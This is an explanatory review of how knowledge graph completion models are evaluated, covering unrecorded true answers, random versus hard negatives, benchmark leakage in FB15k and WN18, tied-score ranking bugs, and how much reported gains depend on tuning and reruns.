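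The highest recent MRR reported on FB15k-237 is not comparable with the others. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.502 and compares it with ReaLM's 0.467. The 0.502 covers 22,850 queries, while the usual protocol gives 40,932. Wang, Lin and colleagues appear to score each question by its highest-ranked answer, as in Zhou and colleagues' macro-average, which is defensible but easier. Even so, their system's Hits@1 is 0.367, below ReaLM's 0.402.

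### Who checks the unrecorded answers now?

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues had anyone check whether the answers marked wrong were true. This is a serious gap because the model must pick one entity from a shortlist, even if several are correct. If Lancashire, Suffolk and Pontefract are all on the list for England, only Pontefract earns credit, and the question does not indicate which of the three is the expected answer.

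An example in *GS-Quant* shows how this can distort conclusions. The query asks which degree goes with Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, and the recorded answer is Bachelor of Arts. Without the codes, the system answered Master of Arts, which Xie and colleagues label a "Wrong Degree Level", and they credit the codes with fixing the mistake. But Royal Holloway also awards a Master of Arts, so the codes improved the match with Freebase without correcting a false answer.

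Letting a language model write its answer freely removes the shortlist but creates new problems. In *GS-KGC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to do this and reached 34.0% Hits@1 on FB15K-237-N, against 29.2% for the best earlier system they list. Most of the benefit came from listing the answers already in the graph and asking the model for a different one. Without that list, Hits@1 fell to about 23%. On WN18RR, 39% of the model's answers in one direction and 45% in the other were not among the benchmark's entities. The model often failed to reproduce entity labels such as "stool NN 2", which means the second sense of the noun.

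They did look at answers outside the benchmark, by asking two language models, Qwen-plus and GPT-4o, about failed predictions and accepting those that both found reasonable. They give examples but no totals. One accepted answer, that the blues singer Koko Taylor belongs to Chicago blues, is correct. Another was that the country singer Waylon Jennings died in Phoenix. The benchmark lists Chandler, a separate city in the same metropolitan area, so the models accepted a close but wrong answer as if it were a fact missing from the benchmark.

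The most careful check of this kind comes from 2023 and tested models that are now obsolete. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania et al., 2023) argued that showing what a language model would add to a graph requires people to judge facts the graph doesn't yet contain. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski et al., 2023) then applied this to GPT-3, using Wikidata entities with no recorded answer for a relation, a kind of query that link prediction leaves out. Crowd workers checked 800 of the model's most confident predictions with a web search.

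The workers judged 90% of the predictions correct or likely, and Veseli and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at that accuracy. The 90% is an average weighted by the number of facts the model could add for each relation. Two thirds of those facts concern the language in which something is written, where accuracy was 92%. The unweighted average over the 16 relations is 74%. Accuracy varied widely between relations: it was 100% for official languages, 24% for owners and 14% for capitals.

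Language models can also get some answers right without remembering the particular fact. Veseli and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often guessed a person's native language from the name alone. An embedding model cannot do that because it does not take the name as input.

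## Can treating unobserved triples as false also flatter models?

Missing facts lower a model's scores because they gather near the top of its ranking, but the other unobserved triples can raise its scores. Most of these resemble (Warsaw, advised, Poland), which a model can reject after learning very little. A test that takes its false triples from this majority gives the model credit for easy rejections.

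### How triple classification works

In triple classification, a model labels single triples true or false. Embedding models output scores, not labels, so the evaluator has to convert one into the other:

1. For every true triple in the validation and test sets, create a negative example by replacing the head or tail with a random entity.
2. For each relation, choose the cut-off score that labels the most validation triples correctly.
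3. Label a test triple true if its score is above its relation's cut-off.
4. Report accuracy, the share of test triples with the right label.

Half of the triples are true, so guessing gives 50%.

Step 1 makes the closed-world assumption, but it rarely creates a true triple. Lv and colleagues found that only about 5% of the negatives in their classification test were true. The bigger problem is that the false ones are usually absurd. Suppose the random entity that replaces Warsaw in (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw) comes from YAGO3-10, which is mostly about people. Curie's new birthplace will probably be a footballer or an actor, and a model can reject the triple if it has learned only that birthplaces are places. A plausible wrong answer, such as Kraków, is rarely drawn from over 100,000 entities. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *On Evaluating Embedding Models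 for Knowledge Base Completion* and cite earlier tests in which most models reached at least 93% accuracy.

### What happens with harder negatives

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared random negatives with hard ones. They made each hard negative by replacing an entity with the highest-scoring entity of a different type, counting two entities as the same type if they occur with similar relations. The difference in type made it safe to label these triples false. The table gives accuracy in percent.

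| Graph | Negatives | DistMult | RotatE | TuckER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | random | 95.2 | 94.4 | 77.6 |
| FB15k-237 | hard | 47.6 | 49.1 | 57.4 |
| WN18RR | random | 83.3 | 84.8 | 72.0 |
| WN18RR | hard | 39.5 | 42.0 | 55.8 |
| YAGO3-10 | random | 94.9 | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| YAGO3-10 | hard | 45.5 | 42.9 | 45.2 |

On YAGO3-10, DistMult's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 45.5%, below the 50% that guessing or accepting every triple would give. The most likely explanation is that the cut-offs were set using random negatives and were far too lenient for hard ones, so part of the fall comes from badly placed cut-offs rather than the models' scores. The ranking of the models also changed. TuckER was the least accurate on random negatives in all three graphs but the most accurate on hard ones in two of them.

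Cut-offs matter in practice, since anyone who uses a model to add facts to a graph has to decide which scores are high enough. Link prediction never tests this. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Triple | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| (Warsaw, isLocatedIn, Poland) | 0.9 | yes |
| (Warsaw, isLocatedIn, Germany) | 0.8 | no |
| (Rosemère, isLocatedIn, Quebec) | 0.6 | yes |
| (Rosemère, isLocatedIn, Ontario) | 0.5 | no |

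The right answer ranks first for both towns, so the MRR on these two queries is a perfect 1. But no single score cut-off for isLocatedIn separates the true triples from the false ones, because the false triple about Warsaw scores higher than the true one about Rosemère.

This gap can be wide even on Kinship and Nations, two small graphs with no missing facts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report ranking scores of about 0.8 for MRR and 100% for Hits@10. They then classified the true triples together with the top wrong answers of RotatE and TuckER. The best precision, the share of triples labeled true that are true, was 25.2% on Kinship and 22.9% on Nations. Missing facts cannot explain this low precision. The perfect Hits@10 is also less impressive than it sounds, at least on Nations, which has only 14 entities. A random order would put the correct answer in the top ten at least 71% of the time.

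### YAGO3-TC: people label the top answers

To get reliable labels on a larger graph, Pezeshkpour and colleagues built YAGO3-TC:

1. They drew 1,000 test triples at random from YAGO3-10, leaving out one relation that has a near-inverse.
2. RotatE and TuckER each supplied their ten highest-scoring heads and tails for every triple. Without repeats, this gave 28,364 triples.
3. Simple rules rejected the plainly wrong answers, as they did in the pooling by Zhou and colleagues.
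4. Three crowd workers looked up each remaining triple, using Wikipedia and Google. If at least two accepted it, it counted as true. If only one did, two more workers checked it and both had to agree.

One question asked which teams the footballer Carles Puyol played for, with Barcelona, Real Madrid and Manchester United among the options. As a quality check, the workers also judged 100 known facts and accepted 96 of them. Of the triples, 2,976 (10.5%) were true.

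| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 29.4% | 11.6% | 86.6% |
| RotatE | 27.0% | 10.9% | 83.7% |
| TuckER | 63.3% | 14.4% | 50.3% |
| Types only | 32.2% | 11.8% | 84.8% |
| Random labels | 80.9% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| RotatE, cut-offs from human-labeled triples | 88.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% |

Recall is the share of the true triples that a method accepts. Precision is more informative than accuracy here, because a program that labeled every triple false would reach 89.5% accuracy, more than any method in the table. RotatE accepted about 22,900 of the 28,364 triples, but only about 2,500 of the accepted triples were true. The types-only method, which accepts any triple whose head and tail have suitable types for the relation, did about as well as DistMult and RotatE. Better cut-offs raised RotatE's precision to 42.1%, but it then missed 87% of the true triples.

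A poor cut-off is not the whole explanation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also report the chance that a random true triple scores higher than a random false one. This measure needs no cut-off, and guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.61 for DistMult, 0.58 for RotatE, 0.64 for TuckER and 0.61 for types alone.

These figures make the models look worse than they would on an ordinary mix of triples. Every candidate came from the top answers of RotatE or TuckER, two of the models under test, so the set leaves out the vast number of false triples that both models ranked low. It tests how well a model separates true from false among plausible answers, and a model that accepted all of them would have a precision near 10%. DistMult supplied no candidates, so the set lacks false triples that only DistMult scores highly, which favors DistMult. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planned to reduce this bias with a hidden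 test set that would grow as new models submitted their predictions.

### CoDEx and the meaning of "unknown"

*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) introduced three benchmarks from Wikidata, two of which include hand-verified false triples. To find them, Safavi and Koutra collected tails that five embedding models ranked in their top ten, kept those of the right type that were not in the graph, and labeled each resulting triple true or false. Only the false ones became negative examples. One is that Chopin was a conductor. Another is (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO), which seems plausible because Vatican City is a UNESCO World Heritage Site.

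Two outside annotators judged 100 of the candidates and agreed with the researchers 89.5% of the time. In most disagreements the researchers had called a triple true and the annotator had called it false. The reverse happened for only about 2 in 100 candidates, so few of the negatives should be missing facts.

The table gives accuracy on CoDEx-M, the middle-sized benchmark, with three kinds of negatives. "Frequent" means that common tails were more likely to be selected.

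| Model | Random | Frequent | Verified hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| TransE | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ComplEx | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| ConvE | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% |
| TuckER | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

Random negatives made the task look almost solved and also changed the models' ranking. TransE ranked first on random negatives and last on verified ones. The gaps between models are small, but a similar reversal occurs elsewhere. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites a biological task, predicting where cells chemically modify proteins. A new model beat an older one on the benchmark's constructed negatives, but the advantage reversed on reconstructed negatives in seven of eight tests.

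An accuracy of about 82% is much better than the results on YAGO3-TC, but CoDEx has one false triple for each true one, while YAGO3-TC has more than eight. At YAGO3-TC's ratio, the same accuracy would give a precision of only about a third.

InferWiki adds a third label, unknown. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Are Missing Links Predictable?*, objected that many test triples in FB15k-237 cannot be inferred from the training data. For example, nobody could tell that a man lives in Florida just from knowing that he is American and was born in Atlanta. They built InferWiki by using mined rules to choose test triples that do follow from the training triples. Annotators labeled the rule-generated triples missing from Wikidata as positive, negative or unknown.

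In InferWiki, an "unknown" triple is one that the annotators judged to be false but that the training data cannot rule out, which differs from the term's meaning under the open-world assumption. Annotators first decided whether a triple was true, using any source they liked, and had to call it false if they found no evidence for it. They then divided the false triples into those that the supplied triples contradicted and those that they left open. The "unknown" label therefore tests whether a model recognizes the limits of its training data, not whether it can find missing facts. Treating a lack of evidence as falsehood is also a closed-world assumption, though a much safer one than relying on a single graph.

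Cao and colleagues compared the usual two-way test, in which unknown triples count as negative, with a three-way test that uses two cut-offs per relation. On the smaller of InferWiki's two versions, ConvE was the most accurate model in both tests, scoring 89.7% in the two-way test and 80.3% in the three-way test. TuckER dropped from second place, at 86.1%, to last, at 70.9%. Some of the drop is unavoidable because choosing among three labels is harder than choosing between two. The three-way scores also depended heavily on where the cut-offs were set.

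The larger version of InferWiki also includes random negatives, made only for relations that usually have one answer. Even so, a manual check found that 15.7% of a sample had the wrong label. That is three times the share Lv and colleagues found, but the figures may not be comparable, since Cao and colleagues also count a negative as wrong if it should have been labeled unknown.

Newer tests of triple verification still vary in how they obtain false triples. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) randomly changes FB15k triples, while acknowledging that a statement missing from a graph isn't necessarily false. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) replaces entities with others of the same type, then manually removes any resulting triple that the evidence supports. It cautions that accuracy on such a set doesn't estimate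 how many errors a real graph contains. *AgentKGV* (2026) includes a small set that comes closer to real use, with 337 true and 114 false triples from a Korean company's graph. The false triples are mistakes made by the extraction software, and people checked every triple in the set.

### Hard negatives without human labels

Graphs with hundreds of millions of triples are too large to check by hand, so in their 2025 study, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues generated hard negatives automatically from Freebase. To replace a tail, they took the highest-ranked entity in a model's list that shared a type with the correct tail and formed a triple absent from the data. They replaced heads the same way. For comparison, they made easier negatives from entities that shared no type with the original. These are the accuracies on the version of the data with direct links.

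| Model | Head replaced, same type | Head replaced, different type | Tail replaced, same type | Tail replaced, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 57% | 80% | 60% | 91% |
| DistMult | 58% | 93% | 61% | 94% |
| ComplEx | 59% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| RotatE | 58% | 92% | 62% | 90% |

On this version and the one that keeps Freebase's extra nodes, accuracy was 54% to 62% on negatives of the same type and 77% to 95% on other negatives. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn which types fit together, and much less about which entity of the right type is correct. This was not visible in the ranking scores. RotatE had the best MRR on both versions, but ComplEx matched or beat its accuracy in all eight comparisons.

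But the hard negatives are highly ranked triples that are merely absent from the data, and missing facts are concentrated among such triples. The test therefore makes the closed-world assumption again, where it is often wrong. Nobody checked how many of these negatives are true. Data from Lv and colleagues suggest that about 30% of the top-ranked answers that benchmarks mark wrong are correct. If that rate held here and a model had accepted all the triples wrongly labeled false, correcting the labels would raise its accuracy by 15 points, to between 69% and 77%. Missing facts could therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

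Random negatives are nearly always false but too easy, while automatic hard negatives are difficult but less certain to be false. Human labeling avoids both problems but is expensive.

### Ranking pairs of entities

Link prediction ranks the test answer against every candidate entity, so it uses no sampled negatives. It still leaves out most false triples, because each query comes from a true triple and therefore always makes sense and has an answer. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits question answering, where people ask sensible questions, but not completion, where a program has to avoid adding nonsense to the graph.

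DistMult makes the problem easy to see. Its score for a triple is

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h_d r_d t_d,

where h, r and t are the vectors for the head, relation and tail. Swapping the head and the tail leaves the sum unchanged. If DistMult gives a high score to the true triple (Herbert Simon, nominatedFor, Nobel Prize), it gives the same score to (Nobel Prize, nominatedFor, Herbert Simon). Link prediction never exposes the error, because no test triple has a prize as the head of nominatedFor.

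Wang and colleagues proposed entity-pair ranking instead. For each relation r, the model ranks all pairs of entities as answers to the query (?, r, ?), which is about 211 million pairs on FB15k-237. The evaluator removes the pairs in the training and validation sets and counts the test triples among the top 100. Hits@100 for a relation is this count divided by 100 or by the relation's number of test triples, whichever is smaller. The overall score is an average over relations that gives more weight to those with more test triples.

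The table compares this with the usual Hits@10 for link prediction, in percent. RuleN is a simple rule-learning system. The "typed" columns give the results after Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose types did not fit the relation.

| Model | FB15k, link prediction | FB15k, pairs | FB15k, pairs, typed | FB15k-237, link prediction | FB15k-237, pairs | FB15k-237, pairs, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
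| DistMult | 84.5 | 10.4 | 36.4 | 43.2 | 4.2 | 18.1 |
| TransE | 77.7 | 36.3 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| ComplEx | 83.3 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| RESCAL | 68.7 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| RuleN | 87.0 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

On FB15k, DistMult and RuleN performed almost equally well in link prediction, but RuleN did far better in entity-pair ranking. Much of DistMult's deficit came from nonsensical predictions that a type check can remove. On FB15k-237, all the embedding models scored slightly above RuleN after the type check. Many of the errors that entity-pair ranking penalizes are therefore easy to fix, at least in graphs with good type information.

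Missing facts lower scores more in entity-pair ranking than in link prediction. In link prediction, the only missing facts that can push a test answer down are other answers to the same question, so Rosemère competes with other unrecorded places in Quebec but not with unrecorded places in France. In entity-pair ranking, every isLocatedIn fact missing from the graph competes for the same top 100 positions. Suppose a relation has 50 test triples and 200 missing facts, and a perfect model ranks all 250 at the top in random order. On average, only 20 of the 50 test triples will be in the top 100, so the model will score 40%. Missing facts cannot affect the birthplace query in link prediction, but they can affect birthplace test triples in entity-pair ranking because the list also includes other people's unrecorded birthplaces.

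Wang and colleagues measured some of this effect on WN18, where they could derive extra true triples from the whole of WordNet. They examined each model's top 100 predictions for the five most frequent relations and counted unobserved triples as true if they followed from symmetry or transitivity. For the relation linking a word to those derived from it, RESCAL's top 100 contained 6 test triples but 68 true ones. For the relation from a member to its group, the count rose from 16 to 47 for TransE and from 74 to 83 for ComplEx. The order of the six models did not change for any of the five relations. That is reassuring, but WordNet's relations are unusually regular, and Freebase has no fuller version to check against.

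Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues ran the test on their large Freebase data and gave every relation equal weight. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model places test triples near the top of its first 100 results. RotatE scored highest, with 0.20 using direct links and 0.13 using the extra nodes. The scores are low partly because of real mistakes and partly because of facts missing from the graph, and nobody has separated the two in data this large.

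### Predicting which relations apply

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues also object that link prediction assumes the relation applies to the entity. They introduced property prediction to remove this hint. Each test case pairs an entity with a relation that the training set never records for it. The model scores the entity with every relation and every possible tail, and the evaluator records the correct relation's rank among all relations.

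| Model | Link prediction MRR | Property prediction MRR |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| DistMult | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| RotatE | 0.80 | 0.40 |

These results are for the data with direct links. The two columns measure different tasks, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.40 does not mean that link prediction overstates RotatE's ability by a factor of two. Property prediction compares scores across relations, but standard training does little to make those scores comparable, because its negative examples usually change the head or tail and keep the relation.

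Missing facts also affect the evaluation of property prediction. If a model ranks birthplace first for a person with no recorded birthplace, it has correctly identified a missing property, but the evaluator counts this as an error whenever the test case is about another relation.

Benchmark builders usually discard obscure entities, which also helps models because these entities never compete with the test answers. Li measured the effect on WN18RR by training models on a larger part of WordNet and adding 71,094 discarded word senses to the 41,105 that the benchmark keeps. For about half of the queries, at least one restored word sense scored above the right answer. But the MRR of the five embedding models fell by 0.006 to 0.013, so leaving these entities out had inflated their scores only slightly.

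Restoring the word senses reversed one of the 15 pairwise model comparisons. DistMult had been more likely than ConvE to score the right answer above a random candidate, but ConvE moved ahead on the longer list. DistMult kept its lead on MRR, and the reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the restored word senses to match how well connected the benchmark's original ones are.

### Negative facts that someone has stated

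Evaluators could avoid guessing which triples are false if graphs recorded negative facts as well as positive ones, but few graphs do. *Plausibility-Driven Prioritization of Candidate Biomedical Annotations* (2026) sampled its false triples because biomedical graphs lack explicit ones. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (Sousa and Paulheim, 2025) used two graphs that do record negative facts.

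The first is a collection of 453,325 negative statements about Wikidata entities. A program compares an entity with similar ones and infers that an attribute they share is false for that entity if Wikidata doesn't record it. Sousa and Paulheim give the example of Barack Obama. Wikidata lists "lawyer" as an occupation for several American presidents but not for Obama, so the program infers that he was not a lawyer. But Obama practiced law in Chicago before he entered national politics. The method marks missing facts as false when they are plausible, and plausible facts are the most likely to be true.

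The second source rests on better evidence, which does not depend on what the graph omits. The Gene Ontology describes what proteins do, and biologists have added negative statements by tracing how protein families evolved. If an ancestral protein had a function that one branch later lost, the graph can record that proteins in that branch lack it.

Sousa and Paulheim used the statements only for training. They trained one model on positive statements and another on negative ones, then gave each model negative examples made with the replacement entities the other scored highest. On Wikidata this raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.047 to 0.101 and DistMult's from 0.069 to 0.096, but TransE's only from 0.101 to 0.104. They still tested with filtered ranking, which counts every unrecorded answer as wrong.

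One of their baselines is a reason for caution about such tests. They trained models on the negative statements alone and tested how well they ranked the true answers. ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.048, compared with 0.047 after training on the positive statements, and TransE reached 0.093, compared with 0.101. Only DistMult did clearly worse, at 0.041 compared with 0.069. Sousa and Paulheim see this as a sign that plausible negatives are useful for training. It may also mean that some of the negatives are true, as in Obama's case, or that a model can score as well on this test by learning which answers are plausible as by learning which are true.

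## How much of the reported gain has causes other than better prediction?

Scores could rise without better prediction even if every graph were complete. The training set may reveal test answers, researchers may tune a new model more carefully than the older one they compare it with, or the evaluation code may contain a bug.

The table shows MRR for models from TransE to a 2026 language-model system. The rows up to 2019 come from *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, for which Akrami and colleagues reran published models with public code. Where they used two programs for one model, the table gives results from the program they ran on all three benchmarks. The row for DualE, an embedding model, comes from *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026), which collected scores for 20 models from earlier papers.

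| Year | Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.224 | Akrami and colleagues |
| 2014 | DistMult | 0.423 | 0.238 | 0.371 | Akrami and colleagues |
| 2016 | ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.398 | Akrami and colleagues |
| 2018 | ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.429 | Akrami and colleagues |
| 2019 | RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.476 | Akrami and colleagues |
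| 2019 | TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.451 | Akrami and colleagues |
| 2021 | DualE | 0.813 | 0.365 | 0.492 | Gul and Bhat |
| 2026 | GS-Quant | – | 0.455 | 0.635 | Xie and colleagues |

ReaLM scores 0.467 on FB15k-237, slightly higher than GS-Quant. MRR on FB15k doubled between 2013 and 2019, but the same models gained only 0.067 on FB15k-237, which comes from the same data. DistMult and ComplEx scored below the older TransE there.

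### Test answers in the training set

Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction. When an editor recorded that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View*, the graph gained both (A Room with a View, directedBy, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, directorOf, A Room with a View). Bordes and colleagues split FB15k's triples at random, so one of the two often landed in the training set and the other in the test set. To answer (A Room with a View, directedBy, ?), a model then only has to learn from thousands of other pairs that the two relations are the reverse of each other. This question doesn't come up when completing a real graph, because an edit always adds both triples together.

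Akrami and colleagues found the reverse triple in the training set for 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples, or 70%. In WN18 the figure was 93%. Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form reverse pairs such as has_part and part_of, and three more are symmetric, meaning they hold in both directions. Akrami and colleagues then wrote a simple program that finds relations with largely the same entity pairs and copies answers between them. The table compares the program's Hits@1, in percent, with those of four other methods.

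| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 71.6 | 1.1 | 96.4 | 34.8 |
| AMIE (mined rules) | 75.1 | 22.5 | 93.9 | 35.6 |
| TransE | 26.9 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 5.1 |
| RotatE | 73.8 | 23.9 | 94.4 | 42.5 |
| TuckER | 72.9 | 26.2 | 94.6 | 42.8 |

On FB15k the program came within about two points of the best embedding model, and on WN18 it beat all of them.

Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237 in 2015 to remove training triples that reveal test answers. They kept FB15k's 401 most frequent relations, then only one relation from each pair that linked nearly the same entities, which left 237. They also deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities already had a direct link in the training set. This last step removes some fair questions too. Immanuel Kant was born and died in Königsberg, so a training triple with his birthplace would exclude the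 question of where he died. Dettmers and colleagues, who introduced ConvE in 2018, made WN18RR by keeping one relation from each reverse pair in WN18.

Every method scored far lower on the new benchmarks. ConvE's MRR fell from 0.698 on FB15k to 0.305 on the corrected version, and from 0.945 on WN18 to 0.429 on WN18RR. AMIE's MRR fell from 0.797 to 0.308 on the first pair and from 0.940 to 0.357 on the second.

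Leaked answers explain about three fifths of ConvE's fall from FB15k to FB15k-237, if we take its score of 0.454 on the FB15k relations without redundancy as its score without leakage. FB15k-237 is also harder because it has little more than half as many training triples as FB15k and its test set leaves out all directly linked pairs.

Leakage also helped some models more than others. ComplEx had a higher Hits@10 than TransE on FB15k (83.2% to 62.4%) but a lower one on FB15k-237 (42.3% to 47.5%). Akrami and colleagues suspected that TransE's successors had improved mostly on leaked triples. They report that, among the FB15k test triples on which each successor had a better reciprocal rank than TransE, 78% to 86% had a reverse or duplicate in the training set. But somewhere between 70% and 78% of all FB15k test triples had one, so the figures for ConvE, RotatE and TuckER (78% to 79%) are close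 to what an improvement spread evenly over the test set would produce. Only DistMult and ComplEx, at about 85%, clearly gained more on leaked triples.

### What the corrected benchmarks still give away

WN18RR kept WordNet's symmetric relations. The largest, derivationally_related_form, links words with the same root and accounts for over a third of the training triples. A test triple is easy to predict if the training set contains the same triple in the opposite direction, as it does for 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples.

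The models that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested had an MRR above 0.95 on that third. They also wrote a rule that finds the entities that the training set links to the query entity in the opposite direction and ranks them by their number of links. The rule reached an MRR of 0.338 on WN18RR, compared with 0.478 for RotatE, although it can answer only the questions whose reversed link is in the training set.

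These figures allow a rough estimate of RotatE's score on the rest of the benchmark. If the leaked third averages 0.95, it contributes about 0.32 of the 0.478, and the other two thirds average about 0.24. The same calculation for GS-Quant gives at least 0.45, even if it answered every leaked question perfectly. The score on the questions that weren't leaked has therefore nearly doubled since 2019, and the overall scores understate the difference between the two models.

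Symmetric relations also explain much of TransE's low score. If a relation holds in both directions, adding its vector to the head's can lead to the tail only when that vector is close to zero. The nearest entity is then the head itself, so the right answer ranks second at best. Consistent with this, TransE placed the right answer in the top ten about 93% of the time on WN18RR's many-to-many relations, which are mostly symmetric, yet its Hits@1 over the whole test set was 5.1%. Moving the right answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to a query's reciprocal rank. Doing so on a third of the test set would raise the mean by about 0.17, which is probably more than half of RotatE's lead of 0.25 over TransE.

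YAGO3-10 has a similar problem in its football data. Its relations isAffiliatedTo and playsFor mostly link the same players to the same clubs, and together make up 63% of the test triples. For 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples, the training set contains the same pair under the other relation. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the others.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues report an MRR of around 0.95 on the duplicated triples, but that cannot be right. The duplicates make up half the test set, so they alone would contribute about 0.475 to the overall MRR, more than the 0.471 measured for RotatE on the full test set. Their lookup rule reached 0.286 on YAGO3-10.

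After Akrami and colleagues removed playsFor and the duplicates among symmetric relations, TransE's MRR fell from 0.504 to 0.190, TuckER's from 0.496 to 0.207 and RotatE's from 0.499 to 0.214. TransE went from slightly ahead of both newer models to behind both.

Benchmark builders also made some questions easy by simplifying facts. Freebase used an extra node to join Tokyo, January and the city's average temperature in that month. FB15k removed such nodes and linked their neighbors directly, which left only the statement that Tokyo has a climate in January. Every city has a climate in every month, so a model that learns this pattern gets nearly all such questions right, and TransE scored 0.98 on them. FB15k-237 still contains this relation, but with only 60 triples it hardly affects the average.

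Direct links have a larger effect overall, since they make up two thirds of FB15k's triples. On the large Freebase data that Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues used, RotatE's MRR was 0.92 on direct-link relations and 0.76 on ordinary ones. Its overall MRR was 0.80 on the version with direct links and 0.73 on the version that keeps the extra nodes. The two versions have different test sets, so the 0.07 gap is only a rough measure of how much replacing the extra nodes with direct links raises MRR.

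### Tied scores

Ranking needs a rule for candidates with equal scores. Most models almost never produce ties, so the rule seemed unimportant until some neural networks reported surprisingly large gains. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) noticed in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that these gains did not carry over between benchmarks. ConvKB's published MRR was 21.8% above ConvE's on FB15k-237 and 42.3% below it on WN18RR. CapsE's was 60.9% above ConvE's on FB15k-237 and 3.4% below it on WN18RR. By contrast, RotatE and TuckER beat ConvE by 4% to 11% on both benchmarks.

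The cause was a large number of tied scores. For one FB15k-237 query, ConvKB gave 8,520 of the 14,541 candidates the same score as the right answer. The average number of such ties was 125 for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, compared with 0.002 for ConvE. All three networks contain a step that replaces negative values with zero. In ConvKB and CapsE, this step set about 90% of the values to zero, which left many different triples with identical values by the time the network scored them.

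The published evaluation programs ranked the right answer ahead of every candidate with the same score. In the ConvKB example, if no candidate had scored higher, the right answer would have ranked 1st under this lenient rule, 8,521st if placed last among its ties, and about 4,261st on average if placed at random. A model that gave every triple the same score would get a perfect MRR under the lenient rule. Sun and colleagues reran the models on FB15k-237 with all three rules.

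| Model | Published MRR | Right answer first among ties | At random | Last among ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

Of the four models, CapsE had the highest published score but the lowest under random placement. KBAT's score fell for a different reason. Its training code used test triples when drawing negative examples, and the score dropped sharply once Sun and colleagues fixed that.

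Random placement is the sensible rule because a user of the model would have no basis for choosing among the tied candidates. Five runs with different random choices gave nearly the same scores.

Corrections of this kind spread slowly. Gul and Bhat cite Sun and colleagues' work, but their 2026 collection still lists ConvKB with an MRR of 0.396 on FB15k-237, the highest of its 20 models on that benchmark.

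### The same model with different scores

Developers have an incentive to tune their own model carefully and copy older models' scores from earlier papers. If those scores came from hasty training, the new model appears to bring a gain that better training would have given the old one too. Sun and colleagues credit two earlier works, by Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst in 2017 and by Jain and colleagues, with questioning whether reported improvements came from new model designs or from tuning and different training objectives.

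Published results on FB15k show how much the Hits@10 scores of old models can rise. Where Akrami and colleagues reran a model with more than one program, the middle column gives the best result.

| Model | As first published | Rerun by Akrami and colleagues | Collected by Gul and Bhat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE (2013) | 47.1% | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| DistMult (2014) | 57.7% | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| ComplEx (2016) | 84.0% | 83.2% | 90.5% |
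| RotatE (2019) | 88.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| TuckER (2019) | 89.2% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

TuckER's lead over TransE shrinks from 42 points to 4, and ComplEx overtakes TuckER. DistMult's MRR rose just as sharply, from 0.35 in its first publication to 0.784 in the 2026 collection, close to TuckER's published 0.795. DistMult's scoring function has not changed, so its gain of 0.43 must come from the way people trained or evaluated it. The choice of software alone made a large difference. Akrami and colleagues got an MRR of 0.423 for DistMult with OpenKE, a general toolkit, and 0.651 with the code that ComplEx's developers had released.

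FB15k is a leaky benchmark, and tuning may especially help models learn to exploit the leak. But the MRRs of the same models also vary on FB15k-237.

| Model | Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues | Akrami and colleagues | Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Gul and Bhat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.288 | – | 0.310 |
| DistMult | 0.24 | 0.238 | 0.295 | 0.313 |
| ComplEx | 0.23 | 0.249 | – | 0.349 |
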